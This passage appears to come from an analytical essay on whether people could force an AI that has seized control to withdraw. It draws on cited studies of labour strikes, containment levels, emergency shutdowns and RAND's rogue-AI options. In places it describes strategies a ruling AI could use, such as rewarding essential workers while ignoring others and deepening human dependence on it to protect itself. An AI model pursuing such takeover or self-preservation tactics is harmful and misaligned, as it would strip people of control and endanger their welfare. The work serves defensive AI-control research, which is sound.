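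The people at a chokepoint might also have little reason to help everyone else. In an example Mohseni computes, a small group controls what the AI depends on. Its members stay better off than they were before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if it doesn't care about them. Well before that point, everyone else stays better off only if the AI cares a lot about people. A ruling AI could exploit this by paying its essential workers well and ignoring the rest.

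Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar weakness in a model where AI systems compete to reproduce. People can restore AIs after a failure, and can favor the ones that have helped them. This takes effort, but people who make none may share the benefits, so the behavior can die out. Workers asked to strike against an AI face the same temptation to leave the effort to others, since those who stay on the job will also be free if the AI leaves.

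Lo and Zhao also find that, in their model, AIs that can't restore themselves can't drive the human population to zero, because the AIs decline as the population shrinks. This result concerns competing AIs rather than a single ruler that plans ahead. It also covers only human survival, and an AI could keep its workers alive without giving them back any control.

### When people can't take control back

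Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control from an AI would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. In the first kind, people contain the AI by cutting off the infrastructure it runs on, then eliminate it. They have to prepare in advance to stop the second kind from arising.

Imposing enough costs to make a secure ruling AI withdraw would be nearly impossible, because the conditions that prevent people from defeating it, such as its own power supply and robots, also make it hard to impose costs on it. Yet the argument for withdrawal matters most in this case, since people who can't take control back might still receive it if the AI found the costs of control too high.

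Some of Gruetzemacher's proposed preparations would deliberately keep an AI dependent on people. Robots could be built to need regular authorization from hardware that people control, and people could keep physical switches for large energy systems. If these measures survived a takeover, resisters could withhold authorization or power even after robots had replaced their labor. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the examples have limitations and need expert work.

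Gruetzemacher divides containment into three levels. The mildest affects at most one facility, the next restricts networks and groups of data centers, and the most severe shuts down power and industry on a large scale. The last would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when people are about to lose control permanently.

Stores of food and backup power would reduce this harm and make a threat to shut things down more believable. Gruetzemacher argues that they could therefore deter an AI from trying to take over. They could also help people outlast an AI that had succeeded. In the earlier contest of endurance, winning is worth 1,000 to the AI and 100 to people, and the AI loses 5 a month while people lose 2. Suppose a shutdown adds 35 to the AI's monthly loss and 4 to people's. The AI then loses 4% of its prize each month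 and people lose 6% of theirs, so people are still the weaker side. If preparation reduces their added loss from 4 to 1, they lose only 3% and become the stronger side.

Gruetzemacher's plan conflicts with coercion because it keeps each measure against a hostile AI in place until people have verified that they have neutralized the threat. Otherwise, the AI could recover when the pressure eased. This makes sense for eliminating the AI, but an AI that expects the pressure to continue until it is destroyed has no reason to give up control. For coercion to work, people would have to decide to make the AI leave rather than destroy it, and convince the AI that this was their aim.

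### RAND's assessment of the technical options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, examined three extreme measures. All three might work worldwide, and the United States might be able to start them alone at short notice. The study left out attempts to deter or coerce an AI, so it can't show that coercion would fail. But a measure that barely hurts the AI is unlikely to coerce it.

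| Measure | Main doubts about its effect on the AI | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | Buildings and modern electronics may shield the AI's equipment | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | It has many alternative routes, and the AI might find others | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services |
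| Releasing other AI programs to compete with the AI or remove it | They are speculative and might be too weak | People might lose control of them too |

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore extremely important. Planning with other countries beforehand might provide better options, including local and regional responses that would do less harm.

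The study's test for the nuclear option applies to any attempt to impose costs. The attempt would have to damage the AI's ability to pursue its goals more than it damaged people's ability to survive and keep responding. An AI with shielded robots and backups might recover quickly, while people would have lost the power and communications they need to fight it. Shutting down the internet has a similar problem, because people would have to coordinate the rest of their response without it.

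People's reliance on AI would add to the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists this dependence among the reasons a simple off-switch may not be enough. If an AI ran the hospitals and the food supply, a strike or shutdown that stopped the AI could stop those too. An AI that understood this could protect itself by increasing people's reliance on it, even as its own reliance on people fell.

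### What each kind of AI would require

The easiest AI to dislodge would need people's work, have goals that limited resources could satisfy, and have somewhere safe to go. The table gives a rough judgment of how each combination would change the resisters' task. It assumes that the AI can't easily crush the resistance, since an AI that could would have little reason to leave. A retreat counts as safe if the AI expects to keep what it needs afterwards.

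| Needs people? | Goals | Retreat | What resisters would need | Chance of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Satiable | Safe | A joint refusal to work, with an offer to resume once the AI leaves | Good |
| Yes | Satiable | Unsafe | The same refusal, plus believable protection for the little the AI needs | Fair |
| Yes | Open-ended | Safe | A refusal that lasts, grows with the AI's output and stops it from replacing its workers | Fair, until it can replace them |
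| Yes | Open-ended | Unsafe | The same refusal, plus strong guarantees; without them, enough lost labor to defeat the AI | Poor |
| No | Satiable | Safe | Steady resistance that makes control more trouble than it is worth | Fair |
| No | Satiable | Unsafe | Believable protection first, since more damage wouldn't make leaving safer | Poor |
| No | Open-ended | Safe | Near-certainty that the AI can't end the resistance, and costs that stay above what the territory yields | Poor |
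| No | Open-ended | Unsafe | Probably more than people could impose, so they would have to defeat the AI or prevent its takeover | Very poor |
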